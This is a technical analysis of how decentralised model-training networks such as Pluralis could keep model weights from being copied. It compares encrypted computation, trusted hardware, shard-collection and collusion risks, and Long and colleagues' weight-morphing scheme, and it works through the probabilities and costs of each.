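The method is improving quickly. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on an encrypted 128-token input with a single H100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for an input of the same length. These times cover only reading the prompt, which takes a fraction of a second without encryption. A survey that Das and colleagues cite puts the slowdown from this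 kind of encryption at roughly 10,000-fold.

Spreading the work over home computers would not help much. In one test by You and colleagues, bootstrapping took 15.1 milliseconds on two RTX 5090 GPUs and just as long on eight, although the links between them carried 63 GB per second. Long's ordinary internet connection is 630 times slower.

Both Llama systems encrypt the customer's prompt and leave the weights readable on the server. A network whose own nodes might copy the model would have to encrypt the weights as well. Multiplying two encrypted numbers requires an extra step, called a key switch, that isn't needed when the weight is readable, so the published times are probably too low for such a network.

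Someone also needs the key to decrypt the model's answers, and if the weights are encrypted under the same key, that person can decrypt the weights too. The network could split the key into secret shares and have many nodes decrypt each answer together. That would bring back the risk of collusion, because a coalition with enough shares could decrypt the entire model.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The processor encrypts the area's data in memory, so even someone who controls the operating system sees only scrambled numbers. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to their own memory and to the links between chips.

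The network would also need to verify, through attestation, that a remote machine had this protection. In attestation, the hardware uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a description of the software it has loaded. The network would send the weights only after checking the signature and the description, and would encrypt them so that nothing outside the protected area could read them. This method is much faster than the other two because the calculations inside the protected area run on unencrypted numbers.

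*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs with and without protection on the same eight-GPU B200 server.

| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference with a 229-billion-weight model, four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Inference with the same model, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training a 43-billion-weight mixture of experts | 11% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight dense model, 16-bit | 13% |
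| Training the same dense model, 8-bit | 24% |

The inference results depend on careful configuration, since standard software can lose 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in reporting low figures. However, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, also found a loss of only 4 to 8% on H100s.

Older estimates of the slowdown in training are much higher. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that protection made data-parallel training on four GPUs 8.7 times slower on average. Training GPT-2-XL was 41.6 times slower, or three times slower once they sent its gradients in fewer, larger pieces. But NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so they imitated the encryption with their own code. The B200 results are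 probably the better guide because they come from working hardware.

Pipeline training over the internet might lose even less. Nearly all the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips, and a pipeline moves relatively little. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted path between processor and GPU, a hundred times the speed of Long's internet connection, so the internet would remain the bottleneck. But they did not test traffic between separate machines, so this is an inference from their figures.

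Trusted hardware is weaker in this setting because the possible attacker owns the machine. Lee and colleagues describe NVIDIA's security model, in which an attacker may control all the ordinary software and tap the connections between chips but cannot get inside the chip packages. The model also excludes side channels, such as clues from timing or power use. A cloud customer can accept these limits because the provider controls who enters the building, but a participant at home can take the machine apart and work on it for months.

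Academic researchers carried out such attacks in 2025, using physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment to get past the memory protection of recent Intel and AMD processors. In some cases they extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one and read the weights the network sent it. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

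Sharding would limit the damage from a compromised machine, which would hold only one stage of the model. But an attacker with a working signing key might be able to register fake machines at every stage.

Trusted hardware would also exclude most home participants. Lee and colleagues list the H100, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000 among the GPUs that support it, and the machine also needs a suitable processor. Pluralis-8B ran on consumer cards and the L40S, which are not on that list. A network that required protected GPUs would draw mainly on data centres and professional workstations, and its security would depend on the chipmakers being trustworthy.

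### Whether cost rules these methods out

Long and colleagues reject cryptographic protection because of its "prohibitive computation and/or communication overhead at scale". Current figures for MPC and homomorphic encryption still support that judgment. Even if PUMA's method became 1,000 times faster, a 70-billion-weight model would take about 1.6 seconds per token, three times the network delay in a ten-stage pipeline, and few customers with free alternatives would wait that long.

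The objection doesn't apply to trusted hardware, which slows inference by a few per cent and training by perhaps 10 to 25%. Long and colleagues cite only the original papers on homomorphic encryption and Shamir's scheme when they raise it. The better reasons to avoid trusted hardware are that its owners may be able to break it and that most volunteers don't have it. A network of professional data centres might reasonably decide neither reason matters much.

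A network could also try to save time by using MPC for only part of the model. If it protected one layer of an 80-layer model, and the time fell in proportion, PUMA's projected 27 minutes per token would shrink to about 20 seconds. But a coalition could then copy the other 79 layers, freeze them and train a replacement for the one it lacked. Protecting more layers would make the replacement harder to train, but each one would add about 20 seconds per token.

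## Collecting every stage by pooling shards or rejoining

A network that uses neither cryptography nor trusted hardware gives its nodes plain weights. Someone with one shard from every stage can put them in order and run the model without further training. A single attacker might collect these shards by passing through all the stages over time, or people at different stages might pool theirs.

### One attacker over many rounds

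Long and colleagues calculate the chance that a single attacker succeeds. Their network has S stages with R replicas each. In each round, it fills these R × S places with nodes drawn at random from a larger pool. The attacker controls a share p of the pool, takes part for T rounds and saves every shard it receives.

Each place goes to someone else with probability 1 − p. The attacker misses a stage in one round only if all R of its places go to others, which has a probability of (1 − p)^R. The chance of missing the stage in all T rounds is (1 − p)^(RT), so the chance of having held it at least once is 1 minus that. For all S stages, the chance is:

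[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

Suppose the attacker has ten of the 1,000 nodes in the pool, so p is 0.01, and the network has 32 stages with ten replicas each. The attacker then gets about three of the 320 places in each round.

| Rounds | Chance of having held every stage | Average number of stages held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically zero | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 million | 20.3 |
| 20 | 1% | 27.7 |
| 30 | 20% | 30.4 |
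| 50 | 81% | 31.8 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 32.0 |

The chance of a full set understates the danger, because it stays low until the attacker gets the last few stages, which are the hardest to get. After 30 rounds, the attacker has only a 20% chance of holding every stage but a 79% chance of missing at most two, and could train replacements for those. Cutting the model into more stages doesn't help much. The attacker has an even chance of a full set after about 38 rounds with 32 stages and about 50 rounds with 100.

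Long and colleagues also give a shorter form, (pRT)^S. It replaces the chance of having held a stage with pRT, the average number of times the attacker has held a place there. The two are close only while pRT is small. In the example, pRT is 0.5 after five rounds, while the exact chance is 0.39. Raising both to the 32nd power makes the short form nearly 1,900 times too high. After ten rounds it gives 100% instead of 1 in 2 million, and after twenty it gives more than four billion, which can't be a probability. Long and colleagues rely on the short form when they write that an attack can succeed once T is about 1/(pR), or ten rounds here. By the exact formula, the attacker needs nearly four times as many rounds for a 50% chance of success.

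The formula also assumes that nodes are randomly reassigned in every round. Long and colleagues suggest that T could reach millions or billions of steps, though they concede that switching would be harder in a real network. But T counts new assignments, not training steps. If nodes keep their places, a million training steps are still one round, and an attacker with three places has at most three stages unless it leaves and rejoins.

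### Returning under another name

A network could record each participant's stage and send them back to it if they rejoin. An attacker can avoid this by returning under a new name, which Long and colleagues call a piecewise Sybil attack. They assume that every participant must prove they have at least one working node, but this only limits how many names an attacker can use at once, so one GPU can still serve a hundred names in succession.

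If a node is assigned to one of 32 stages at random each time it joins, it needs 130 assignments on average to collect them all. An attacker with ten nodes would need about 13 assignments per node.

Participants in Pluralis' public runs can get a stage assignment with very little time or effort. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, newcomers identify themselves with a token from HuggingFace, a model-sharing site where anyone can open an account. An authorization service then tells them their stage and gives them a link to its weights and optimizer state. For Pluralis-8B, the download took between tens of seconds and a few minutes. After the download, the node waits in a queue, if there is one, and then spends several hours synchronising with its peers before it trains on any data. A participant could therefore take a shard and leave within minutes, without doing any work for the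 network.

According to Avraham and colleagues, the service sends each newcomer to a stage that needs more capacity. The public dashboard shows how many nodes each stage has, so an attacker could wait until a stage they lacked was short of nodes, and join then. Collecting the five open stages of Pluralis-8B would take about 11 joins with random placement, but perhaps only five with good timing. Outside nodes joined the run nearly 20 times a day, so the attacker's joins would not have stood out by number alone. The attacker still could not have collected the complete model this way, because Pluralis kept two other stages reserved.

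Participants who don't intend to steal the model also receive several stages during a normal run. If SWARM's load balancing moved one node every five minutes in a network of 320, each node would move about 0.9 times a day. With random destinations, the owner of ten nodes would receive all 32 stages in about two weeks. This is a high estimate, because a well-balanced network would make fewer moves. In Pluralis-8B, 176 operators made 669 joins, an average of nearly four each. If each join assigned one of the five stages at random, four joins would give an operator about three different stages. An honest node deletes its old shard, but a routine backup of the machine might keep a copy.

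### Pooling shards

Participants at different stages don't need to wait or move if they are willing to share. Suppose the holder of each replica is willing with probability q, independently of the others. A stage stays out of the coalition's reach only if all R holders refuse, so the chance of covering every stage is:

[1 − (1 − q)^R]^S

This is the earlier formula for a single round, with q in place of p. With ten replicas and 32 stages, the chance of collecting every stage is about one in a million if 10% of holders are willing, 3% if 20% are, 40% if 30% are, and 97% if half are.

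When 30% of holders join the coalition, it has a 40% chance of getting the model, so an honest majority is not enough to protect the weights. They stay secret only if there is at least one stage where every holder refuses. Long and colleagues warn that security weakens if a large portion of participants is dishonest, but a fairly small portion can be enough to expose plain weights.

Replicas make such unanimity less likely, but the network needs them to survive departures. It must keep at least one working node at every stage, just as a coalition needs at least one member at every stage. The table compares the two risks for 32 stages. The second column assumes that each node has a 30% chance of dropping out before anyone can replace it.

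| Replicas per stage | Chance that the network loses a stage | Coalition succeeds if 10% are willing | If 30% are willing | If 50% are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | Practically zero | 0.0001% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 7% | Practically zero | 0.3% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 40% | 97% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 1.6% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If few holders are willing to share, a network can choose a number of replicas that protects reasonably well against both departures and collusion. Ten replicas protect very well against departures and, if 10% of holders are willing, against collusion too. If 30% are willing, the network would have to use only about five. If half are willing, no number of replicas in the table protects well against both.

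Replicas also perform much of the computation, so a network that attracts more hardware has reason to add more. Long and colleagues expect between 3 and 100 replicas per stage. With 100, a coalition would have an 83% chance of collecting every stage even if only 5% of holders were willing to join. The network could use the extra hardware for more stages instead, but each added stage increases the network delay for every answer.

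A network can also manage with few replicas if every stage has a reliable participant. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that a network needs at least one reliable pipeline to keep training when volunteers leave. If one organisation runs that pipeline, as Pluralis did, it holds the whole model. Backups also put the whole model in one party's hands unless different people store the backups of different stages.

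In reality, people's decisions to share are not independent. Someone who runs several replicas of one stage makes a single decision for all of them, which helps the network. But a buyer who offers a large sum may tempt holders at every stage at once. Suppose 10% of holders are normally willing to share, but there is a one-in-ten chance that such an offer raises this to 50%. The coalition's chance of success then rises from one in a million to almost 10%. The public runs are little help in estimating q because none of them has produced a model valuable enough to tempt many people.

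### When old shards still fit

Shards from different points in training may not work together because the weights keep changing. This limits both a lone attacker and a coalition that relies on former participants.

Shards don't have to match exactly, though. In Pluralis-8B, nodes at the same stage averaged only 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight went up to 400 steps between averages. The replicas' weights diverged between averages, yet the network could send data through any combination of replicas. Avraham and colleagues also note that a replica's weights are nearly identical from one step to the next. Shards taken thousands of steps apart probably work together much less well, particularly early in training, when weights change fastest.

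In the first formula, T should therefore include only rounds close enough together for their shards to work together. If that means ten rounds, the attacker in the example has a 1 in 2 million chance of collecting every shard in any given ten. Even an attacker who collected a complete set halfway through training would still have to do the second half, so the excludability ratio would be roughly 0.5.

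This protection fades towards the end of training, when the learning rate is usually low and each update changes the weights less. If the rate falls steadily to zero, the last tenth of the steps accounts for only 1% of the sum of all the learning rates. Shards from anywhere in that tenth should be close to the final ones. Pluralis-8B is an exception because it stopped while its learning rate was still high.

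Once the network starts serving customers, the weights no longer change, so all shards of the finished model fit together. Long and colleagues therefore call this the hardest case to defend. An attacker can collect stages for years while the network pays for its work, so the attack may cost very little on balance.

The number of potential colluders also keeps growing. Suppose each stage has ten replicas, and new people replace a quarter of the holders each month. After a year, 40 people have held each stage. If 10% of them kept their shard and are willing to share it, the chance of covering all 32 stages has risen from one in a million to 62%.

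The network could keep training the model while serving it, so that old and new shards no longer match. But anyone with a complete set from last month can still use that set, and last month's model may be worth nearly as much as the current one.

### Slowing collectors down

The most direct defence against a lone attacker is to let each participant serve only one stage. However, Ryabinin and colleagues found that a pipeline slows down badly over time if nodes never move between stages. Pluralis avoids much of this slowdown by assigning newcomers to the stages that need them, but this works only while enough people are joining, and it makes the next assignment easier to predict. Choosing at random among several understaffed stages might be a fair compromise.

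The authorization service already records each account's nodes and their stages, so it could limit each account to one stage, but an attacker could open more HuggingFace accounts for free. Checking passports or company registrations would make 130 false identities much harder to obtain and would give the network someone to sue. It would also deter people who want to stay anonymous and require an authority that everyone trusts, and an attacker could still pay real people to join.

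Deposits do little to deter copying, because the network can keep the money only if it has evidence of wrongdoing, and other nodes can't detect that a file has been copied. An attacker who otherwise behaves well gets every deposit back. If each identity had to leave $10,000 with the network until the model was retired, an attacker with 130 identities would tie up $1.3 million. At 5% interest, that would cost $65,000 a year, which is trivial compared with the $500 million it took to train the model. Honest participants would have to tie up $3.2 million to fill the 320 places. The network could instead keep all the deposits if the model ever leaked. That would give every holder a reason to refuse to sell, but it would punish hundreds of people for what a few had done.

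A waiting period is useful only if it comes before the node receives any weights. In Pluralis' procedure, the long wait comes after the download. According to Pluralis' *Running Agora*, participants start earning "presence points" as soon as they join, before their node has processed any data. Long and colleagues propose that newcomers wait two rounds and that the network give places to those who waited longest. The two-round wait is mainly meant to protect morphed weights, and with plain weights it only delays the attacker.

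A long queue would be more effective. If 640 nodes were waiting for 320 places and 16 places opened each day, a node that left would wait 40 days to rejoin. An attacker with ten nodes would need well over a year to get 130 assignments. But two thirds of the hardware would be idle, and the owners of idle hardware would probably take it elsewhere. The network would also have to check that every name in the queue had its own GPU, or the attacker could queue under hundreds of names. When a run is full, Pluralis rejects requests to join instead of queueing them, which may favour anyone whose software keeps trying until a place opens.

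Limiting how many nodes can join per day slows honest nodes as much as attackers. At Pluralis-8B's rate, 130 joins would take at least a week even if the attacker took every place. A much lower limit would have shrunk the run, because newcomers had to replace the about 17 outside nodes that left each day.

All of these defences are meant to stop a single actor from passing through many stages. They have almost no effect on 32 people who each joined under their own name, served one stage honestly and kept a copy of its weights. Those people could still combine their shards into the full model a year after it is finished.

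## Unextractable Protocol Models: changing the weights so that old shards do not fit

Collecting a model's shards over time works only if shards from different times fit together. In 2025, Long and colleagues presented a method meant to keep them from fitting at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. At regular intervals, the nodes change the weights on both sides of every stage boundary so that the changes cancel out. The model gives the same answers as before, but a shard from before a change no longer fits a neighbouring shard from after it. The method can't stop participants at different stages from pooling shards they hold at the same moment.

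### One morphing step

In the toy network, the second and third weights are 3 and 0.5. If one node doubles its weight to 6 and the next node halves its own to 0.25, an input of 1 still gives 12. An attacker who combines the old 3 with the new 0.25 gets 6 instead.

Real stages exchange long lists of numbers, so the nodes use matrices. Let V be the last weight matrix before a boundary and U the first one after it. A morphing step then works as follows:

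1. A node before the boundary generates a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹.
2. It sends T to the node after the boundary.
3. The first node replaces V with VT, and the second replaces U with T⁻¹U.
4. Both nodes delete T.

The model's output stays the same because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. At the next step, the nodes draw a new T and apply it to their current weights, so the changes accumulate. If micro-batches can take any route through the replicas, every replica of both stages needs the same T. With ten replicas per stage, 20 nodes would receive each matrix.

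Some networks have a weight matrix on only one side of a boundary. On the other side, the nodes can add an identity matrix, which changes nothing at first, and fold T into it. They can't do this on both sides, because the added matrices would contain nothing the model had learned, so an attacker could remove them.

Suppose the activations are two numbers wide, V and U both start as identity matrices, and T is an anticlockwise turn of 90 degrees at every step. For activations of (2, 1), the first three steps look like this:

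| Step | Total turn in V | What the first node sends | How far U turns it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (2, 1) | 0° |
| 1 | 90° | (−1, 2) | 90° |
| 2 | 180° | (−2, −1) | 180° |
| 3 | 270° | (1, −2) | 270° |

The second node always recovers (2, 1). But if an attacker combines V from step 1 with U from step 3, the first shard sends (−1, 2) and the second turns it back by 270 degrees instead of 90. The result is (−2, −1), which is 180 degrees away from (2, 1).

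In this example, the bridge matrix that would correct this is the turn from step 2 followed by the turn from step 3. An attacker who was at the boundary for steps 1 and 3 has seen T for those steps but not for step 2. They could guess a 90-degree turn, but the activations of a model like Llama 3.2 1B are 2,048 numbers wide, and a random rotation in that many dimensions has about 2.1 million independent angles.

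If the two shards are only one step apart, the bridge is a single T, which the attacker has seen. Long and colleagues therefore make newcomers wait two steps, so that nobody can leave one stage and join its neighbour at the next step.

### RMSNorm and skip connections

Two common parts of a transformer complicate the method. The first is normalization, which rescales the activations before each block. Long and colleagues have a solution for one version, RMSNorm, which divides a token's numbers by their root mean square (RMS) and then multiplies each by a learned factor.

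For (3, 4), the RMS is about 3.54. A 90-degree turn gives (−4, 3), which has the same RMS. But a T that doubles the first number gives (6, 4), with an RMS of about 5.10, so the node would divide by the wrong amount. The learned factors are a problem even with rotations, because each factor applies to one position in the list and a rotation mixes the positions.

The solution moves the learned factors into the next weight matrix. The node also calculates the RMS from XQ instead of the activations X. Q starts as a random rotation, which does not affect the RMS, and each morphing step multiplies it by T⁻¹ to undo the effect of T. If T is always a rotation, the RMS does not change and the node does not need Q.

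The second complication is the skip connection, which adds the activations a block received to the block's output. Suppose activations arrive turned by 90 degrees and the next stage needs them turned by 180. The block's own output is turned by 180 degrees, because the nodes have folded that turn into the block's last matrix. But the activations that bypass the block are still at 90 degrees, so the sum would be wrong. Long and colleagues put another matrix on the bypass, which starts as the identity and supplies the missing turn.

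This extra matrix depends on the boundaries at both ends of the stage. In a simple network without skip connections, a stage's first matrix depends only on the incoming boundary and its last matrix only on the outgoing one. An attacker who copied the stage at two different times could therefore combine the first part of one copy with the last part of the other, which Long and colleagues call partial incompatibility. With a skip connection, at least one matrix requires both ends of the stage to come from the same time, which they call full incompatibility. Transformers already have skip connections, so they get this stronger protection.

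The same approach also works for convolutions, recurrent networks and gated layers such as mixtures of experts. In a mixture, all the experts in a layer would have to use the same T because they all receive activations from the same source.

### Rotations and slight stretches

T should be impossible to guess, but it must not damage the model through rounding errors. These errors depend mainly on T's condition number, the ratio of the most it stretches any vector to the least.

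A rotation stretches nothing, so its condition number is 1. Long and colleagues sample their matrices uniformly from the orthogonal matrices, which are all the possible rotations and reflections. Someone who sees only the morphed weights then has no reason to think one matrix more likely than another. In a test with random weights, the morphed weights were almost perpendicular to the originals, however many matrices were applied. Some information about the original weights remains, because orthogonal matrices don't change a weight matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches different directions.

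Long and colleagues also tried matrices that stretch slightly. These combine two random rotations with a stretch in each direction by a factor of eᵘ, where u is a random number between −ε and ε. They hoped the stretches would be harder for an attacker to undo by retraining, since networks tend to learn smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones. But the limit on the rounding error grows exponentially with the number of steps, whereas with rotations alone it grows only linearly. At ε = 0.1, the condition number can be as high as 1.22, and 1.22¹⁰⁰ is over 400 million.

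Training tends to correct small errors, but nothing corrects them once the model is finished. Long and colleagues therefore keep a 64-bit copy of the weights on disk, apply each T to this copy and load a rounded version onto the GPU. If they instead converted the GPU's weights to 64 bits for each step and then rounded them again, the rounding errors would still add up.

Using typical figures for a large model, "Unextractable Protocol Models" calculates that after 10,000 rotations in 32-bit arithmetic, the error could be up to 100 times the size of the weights. With the 64-bit copy, the limit is about one millionth of their size. The 32-bit limit is far too pessimistic, since the 32-bit models in the paper's tests worked well without the extra copy. The copy takes 8 bytes per weight, so a node with a billion weights would have to read and rewrite 8 GB at every step.

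### Training with Muon and the trouble with Adam

During training, the nodes also have to adjust the optimizer's running averages, or these would move the weights in outdated directions. If W becomes WT, its gradient G becomes G(T⁻¹)ᵀ. For a rotation, (T⁻¹)ᵀ equals T, so the gradient becomes GT, and a node can update its average of past gradients by multiplying it by T.

Adam also keeps an average of the squared gradients, which is harder to adjust. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squares (1, 1). A 45-degree rotation turns the first gradient into (0, 1.41), with squares (0, 2), and the second into (1.41, 0), with squares (2, 0). A node that has stored only (1, 1) can't determine which new squares are correct, because squaring removed the signs.

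Long and colleagues use Muon, an optimizer that keeps only the average gradient. Before each update, Muon sets all the singular values of this average to roughly 1, so the update is about equally strong in every direction. Rotating before or after this operation gives the same result. Training with rotations therefore follows the same path as ordinary training, apart from rounding, but training with stretches does not. With plain gradient descent, for example, a node could correct for stretches only by storing the product of all past matrices, which would let it undo the morphing completely.

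Pluralis-8B used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so it could not have used the method as published. The problem may be manageable. In the settings Avraham and colleagues list, the average of squared gradients kept 95% of its old value at each training step, so only about 5% of an outdated average would remain after 60 steps. Newcomers to the run also spent 100 steps rebuilding their averages before becoming full participants. But if the weights changed every 100 steps, the averages would be unreliable much of the time, and Long and colleagues report no test with Adam.

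Switching a public run to Muon seems possible, since Pluralis reports that models trained with Muon also develop the low-rank weights that its compression relies on. The compression may be a greater obstacle, because every node needs the same fixed embedding table to recover the activations. The nodes would have to rotate this table along with the activations, and anyone who compared two copies from different times could calculate the bridge matrix.

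### Tests on one machine

For the first test, Long and colleagues applied 10,000 random rotations to two trained models, Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity on the WikiText dataset changed by less than 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the old and new next-token probabilities, which would be 0 if they were identical, stayed below 0.00004. In 16-bit arithmetic, errors built up until the models became unusable, unless the 64-bit copy was used.

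At one step every 30 seconds, 10,000 steps take three and a half days. A model in service for a year would go through about a million steps. The error limit for rotations grows in proportion to the number of steps, so after a year it would be about 1 in 10,000 with the 64-bit copy, which still seems safe.

For the second test, they trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens of web text. They modernised the design, for instance by using RMSNorm, and morphed the weights every half million tokens, about 3,800 times per run. The table gives the final loss on text not used in training.

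| Matrices used | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Rotations | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Stretches, ε = 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Stretches, ε = 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| Stretches, ε = 0.5 | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

Rotations made no meaningful difference, since the gaps of 0.01 go in both directions. Stretches with an ε of 0.1 or more did serious damage. The smallest stretches were harmless over this many steps, but rotations are the safer choice for a long run.

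All the tests were simulations on a single machine. No node had to send T over a home connection or wait for a slow neighbour, and none disappeared halfway through a step. In a real network, a node that did so could leave V changed and U unchanged, and the two stages would no longer fit together. The network would need a way to detect and repair this.

### Time, memory and traffic

Long and colleagues report small overheads for Llama 3.2 1B with a morphing step every 30 seconds, and smaller ones for training.

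| | Serving, one step every 30 seconds | Training, one step every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 3% | 1.6% |
| GPU memory | About 10% | Under 1% |
| Traffic | About 0.1% | Not stated |

A step took about 0.05 seconds on an A100 GPU, but 0.05 seconds in every 30 is only 0.17%, not the reported 3%. The figures agree if the 0.05 seconds is for each layer. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so a step would then take 0.8 seconds, or 2.7% of the time. In a real network, the stages could do this work at the same time, which would shorten the pause.

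However, the 3% appears to leave out the work done between steps. Each layer has four extra matrices, two for the skip connections and two for RMSNorm, and the GPU has to multiply every token's activations by them. Long and colleagues put the extra storage at roughly 20% per layer. Avraham and colleagues estimate a layer's weights at about 12 times the square of its width, which would mean the four matrices add a third. The extra arithmetic should be proportionally similar, so the model could slow down by considerably more than 3%. A careful design might avoid most of this extra work, because with rotations the two RMSNorm matrices are unnecessary and a stage with several layers needs to change its rotation only once.

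Wider models make each step slower. About 95% of the 0.05 seconds goes into generating the random rotation, and this work grows with the cube of the width. Pluralis-8B's activations are 2.5 times as wide as Llama 3.2 1B's, so the same calculation would take about 16 times as long. The calculation also needs 64-bit arithmetic, which consumer GPUs generally do much more slowly than an A100.

The 0.1% traffic overhead depends on how much other data the nodes exchange. For Llama 3.2 1B, T takes up 16.8 MB at 4 bytes per number, half as much as the activations for one batch of four 1,024-token sequences. For T to add only 0.1%, the nodes would have to exchange about 500 batches every 30 seconds, or 560 MB per second, which is more than five times what Long's ordinary internet connection can carry. At Pluralis-8B's width, T would be 105 MB, the same size as 125 compressed micro-batches, and would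 take over four seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The sender could avoid nearly all of this traffic by sending a short random seed from which its neighbour could generate the same matrix.

None of this would matter much during training with one step every 100 updates. At Pluralis-8B's average speed, 100 updates took about an hour and a half.

### The chance of catching every stage in time

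An attacker can collect stages over any number of rounds if the weights are plain. Long and colleagues calculate that full incompatibility requires the attacker to collect every stage within three consecutive morphing steps. They assume that the attacker can convert shards from the first and third steps to match those from the second.

As in the earlier formula, the attacker controls a share p of the pool, and the network randomly reassigns all the nodes at every step. The chance of holding a particular stage at some point during three steps is 1 − (1 − p)^(3R), where R is the number of replicas. The attacker needs this for all S stages. If T now stands for the number of steps, there are T − 2 possible windows, so the chance of success is:

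1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S)^(T − 2)

The table shows the results for an attacker with 1% of the pool.

| Stages | Replicas per stage | Chance per three-step window | Steps for an even chance | Time at 30 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 2 in 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | Over 3 trillion years |
| 32 | 30 | 6 in 100 million | 11 million | 11 years |
| 32 | 50 | 0.03% | 2,100 | 17 hours |
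| 32 | 100 | 20% | 5 | 2.5 minutes |
| 8 | 10 | 2 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 11 days |

With 32 stages and ten replicas, the attacker needed only about 38 rounds to have an even chance of success against plain weights. Morphing makes the same attack infeasible. If the pool has 1,000 nodes, so that the attacker has ten, the attack is impossible, because ten nodes can hold at most 30 places in three steps and the attacker needs 32. But the protection weakens quickly as replicas are added. The formula treats overlapping windows as independent, which makes the times in the table somewhat too short, but this error is too small to account for the difference between trillions of years and a few minutes.

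Long and colleagues say the chance stays small if 3pR is below about 0.2. For an attacker with 1% of the pool, that allows only six replicas, but they expect networks to have between 3 and 100. pR is the average number of places the attacker holds at each stage. If a network grows tenfold and the attacker doesn't, p falls as R rises, and the chance stays about the same. If the attacker grows along with the network, p stays the same and the extra replicas raise the chance.

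Most of this protection comes from the skip connections. With only partial incompatibility, the attacker must capture both stages of each neighbouring pair within three steps of each other, but can capture different pairs at different times. For 32 stages and ten replicas, the attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding after about 56 steps, only about 1.5 times as many as with plain weights.

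The calculation for full incompatibility also counts some successful attacks as failures. A stage caught at step 2 accepts activations with step 2's incoming rotation and returns them with step 2's outgoing rotation, so the attacker can leave the stage's weights as they are and multiply the activations by a bridge matrix on their way to the next stage. For example, four consecutive stages caught at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 would work together, because the attacker knows all three one-step bridges.

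Allowing for such chains makes little difference with ten replicas and 32 stages. Counting every possible chain separately still gives a chance of at most 1.5 in 10¹⁸ for each starting step. With more replicas, the difference could be much larger.

### Keeping nodes at one stage

A real network could not reassign every node every 30 seconds, because nodes joining Pluralis-8B sometimes needed minutes to download a shard. Long and colleagues propose that nodes keep the stage they are assigned, in addition to the two-step wait and the queue for free places.

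These rules help against an attacker with fewer nodes than stages. Ten nodes that don't move hold at most ten stages. If one leaves to try for another stage, it has to wait two steps, and another node may be ahead of it in the queue. By the time it gets a new place, its old shard is out of date.

An attacker with 32 nodes, however, would benefit from permanent places. The first 32 random assignments cover about 20 of the 32 stages on average. The attacker leaves one node at each of these stages and has the others rejoin until they land at the missing ones. This takes about 130 assignments in total, the same as for plain weights. The attacker then has a current shard from every stage, and morphing offers no protection. If the network reassigned everyone at random, the attacker would keep losing stages it had. At 30 seconds per step, with 32 nodes in a pool of 1,000 and ten replicas per stage,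 it would need about two and a half years for an even chance of holding every stage at once.

Long and colleagues think an attacker will probably have fewer nodes than the model has stages. That seems optimistic for a valuable model, because 32 GPUs would cost very little compared with training it. Adding stages would raise the number of nodes an attacker needs, but it would also slow the model's answers.

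Permanent places may also help smaller attackers. A node that saves each T instead of deleting it knows the bridge matrices at both its boundaries for as long as it stays, but the formula assumes that attackers know only one-step bridges.

How long newcomers should wait depends on how often the weights change. With one change every 30 seconds, they would wait a minute, which Long and colleagues say authentication would take anyway. Pluralis-8B's newcomers would have waited about three hours with one change every 100 training updates.

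Pluralis would also have to change how new nodes get their weights. In Pluralis-8B, a new node started from a checkpoint up to 500 updates old and spent 400 updates replacing its weights with current averages. If the network morphed the weights every 100 updates, the checkpoint could be five morphing steps out of date, and each further step would mix the node's remaining old weights with the new ones. The network would need to save a new checkpoint after every morphing step.

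This is harder while the network is serving customers, because a newcomer whose download takes two minutes misses four steps. The network could send the missing matrices to let the newcomer update its shard, but every newcomer would then have the matrices needed to convert a shard across four steps.

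## Attempts to make mismatched shards fit again

An attacker who has collected every stage of a morphed model at different times is missing only the bridge matrices, one for each boundary between stages, or 31 for a model with 32 stages. Long and colleagues consider an attacker who calculates these matrices from activations and one who instead retrains the mismatched shards until they work together.

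### Seeing the same input twice

Suppose an attacker serves one stage at time t and saves the activations it sends, X(t). At a later time t′, the attacker serves the next stage and saves the activations it receives, X(t′). If both came from the same text, and nothing but the morphing has changed the model, then

X(t′) = X(t)B,

where B is the bridge matrix. The attacker knows everything in this equation except B.

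In the earlier example with activations two numbers wide, the first node sent (−1, 2) at step 1 and (1, −2) at step 3 for the same input. Rotating either vector by 180 degrees gives the other. If B could be any matrix, the attacker would need two such pairs, because a 2 × 2 matrix has four unknown entries. Llama 3.2 1B has activations 2,048 numbers wide, so the attacker would need 2,048 tokens with linearly independent activations. One prompt of a few thousand tokens might be enough.

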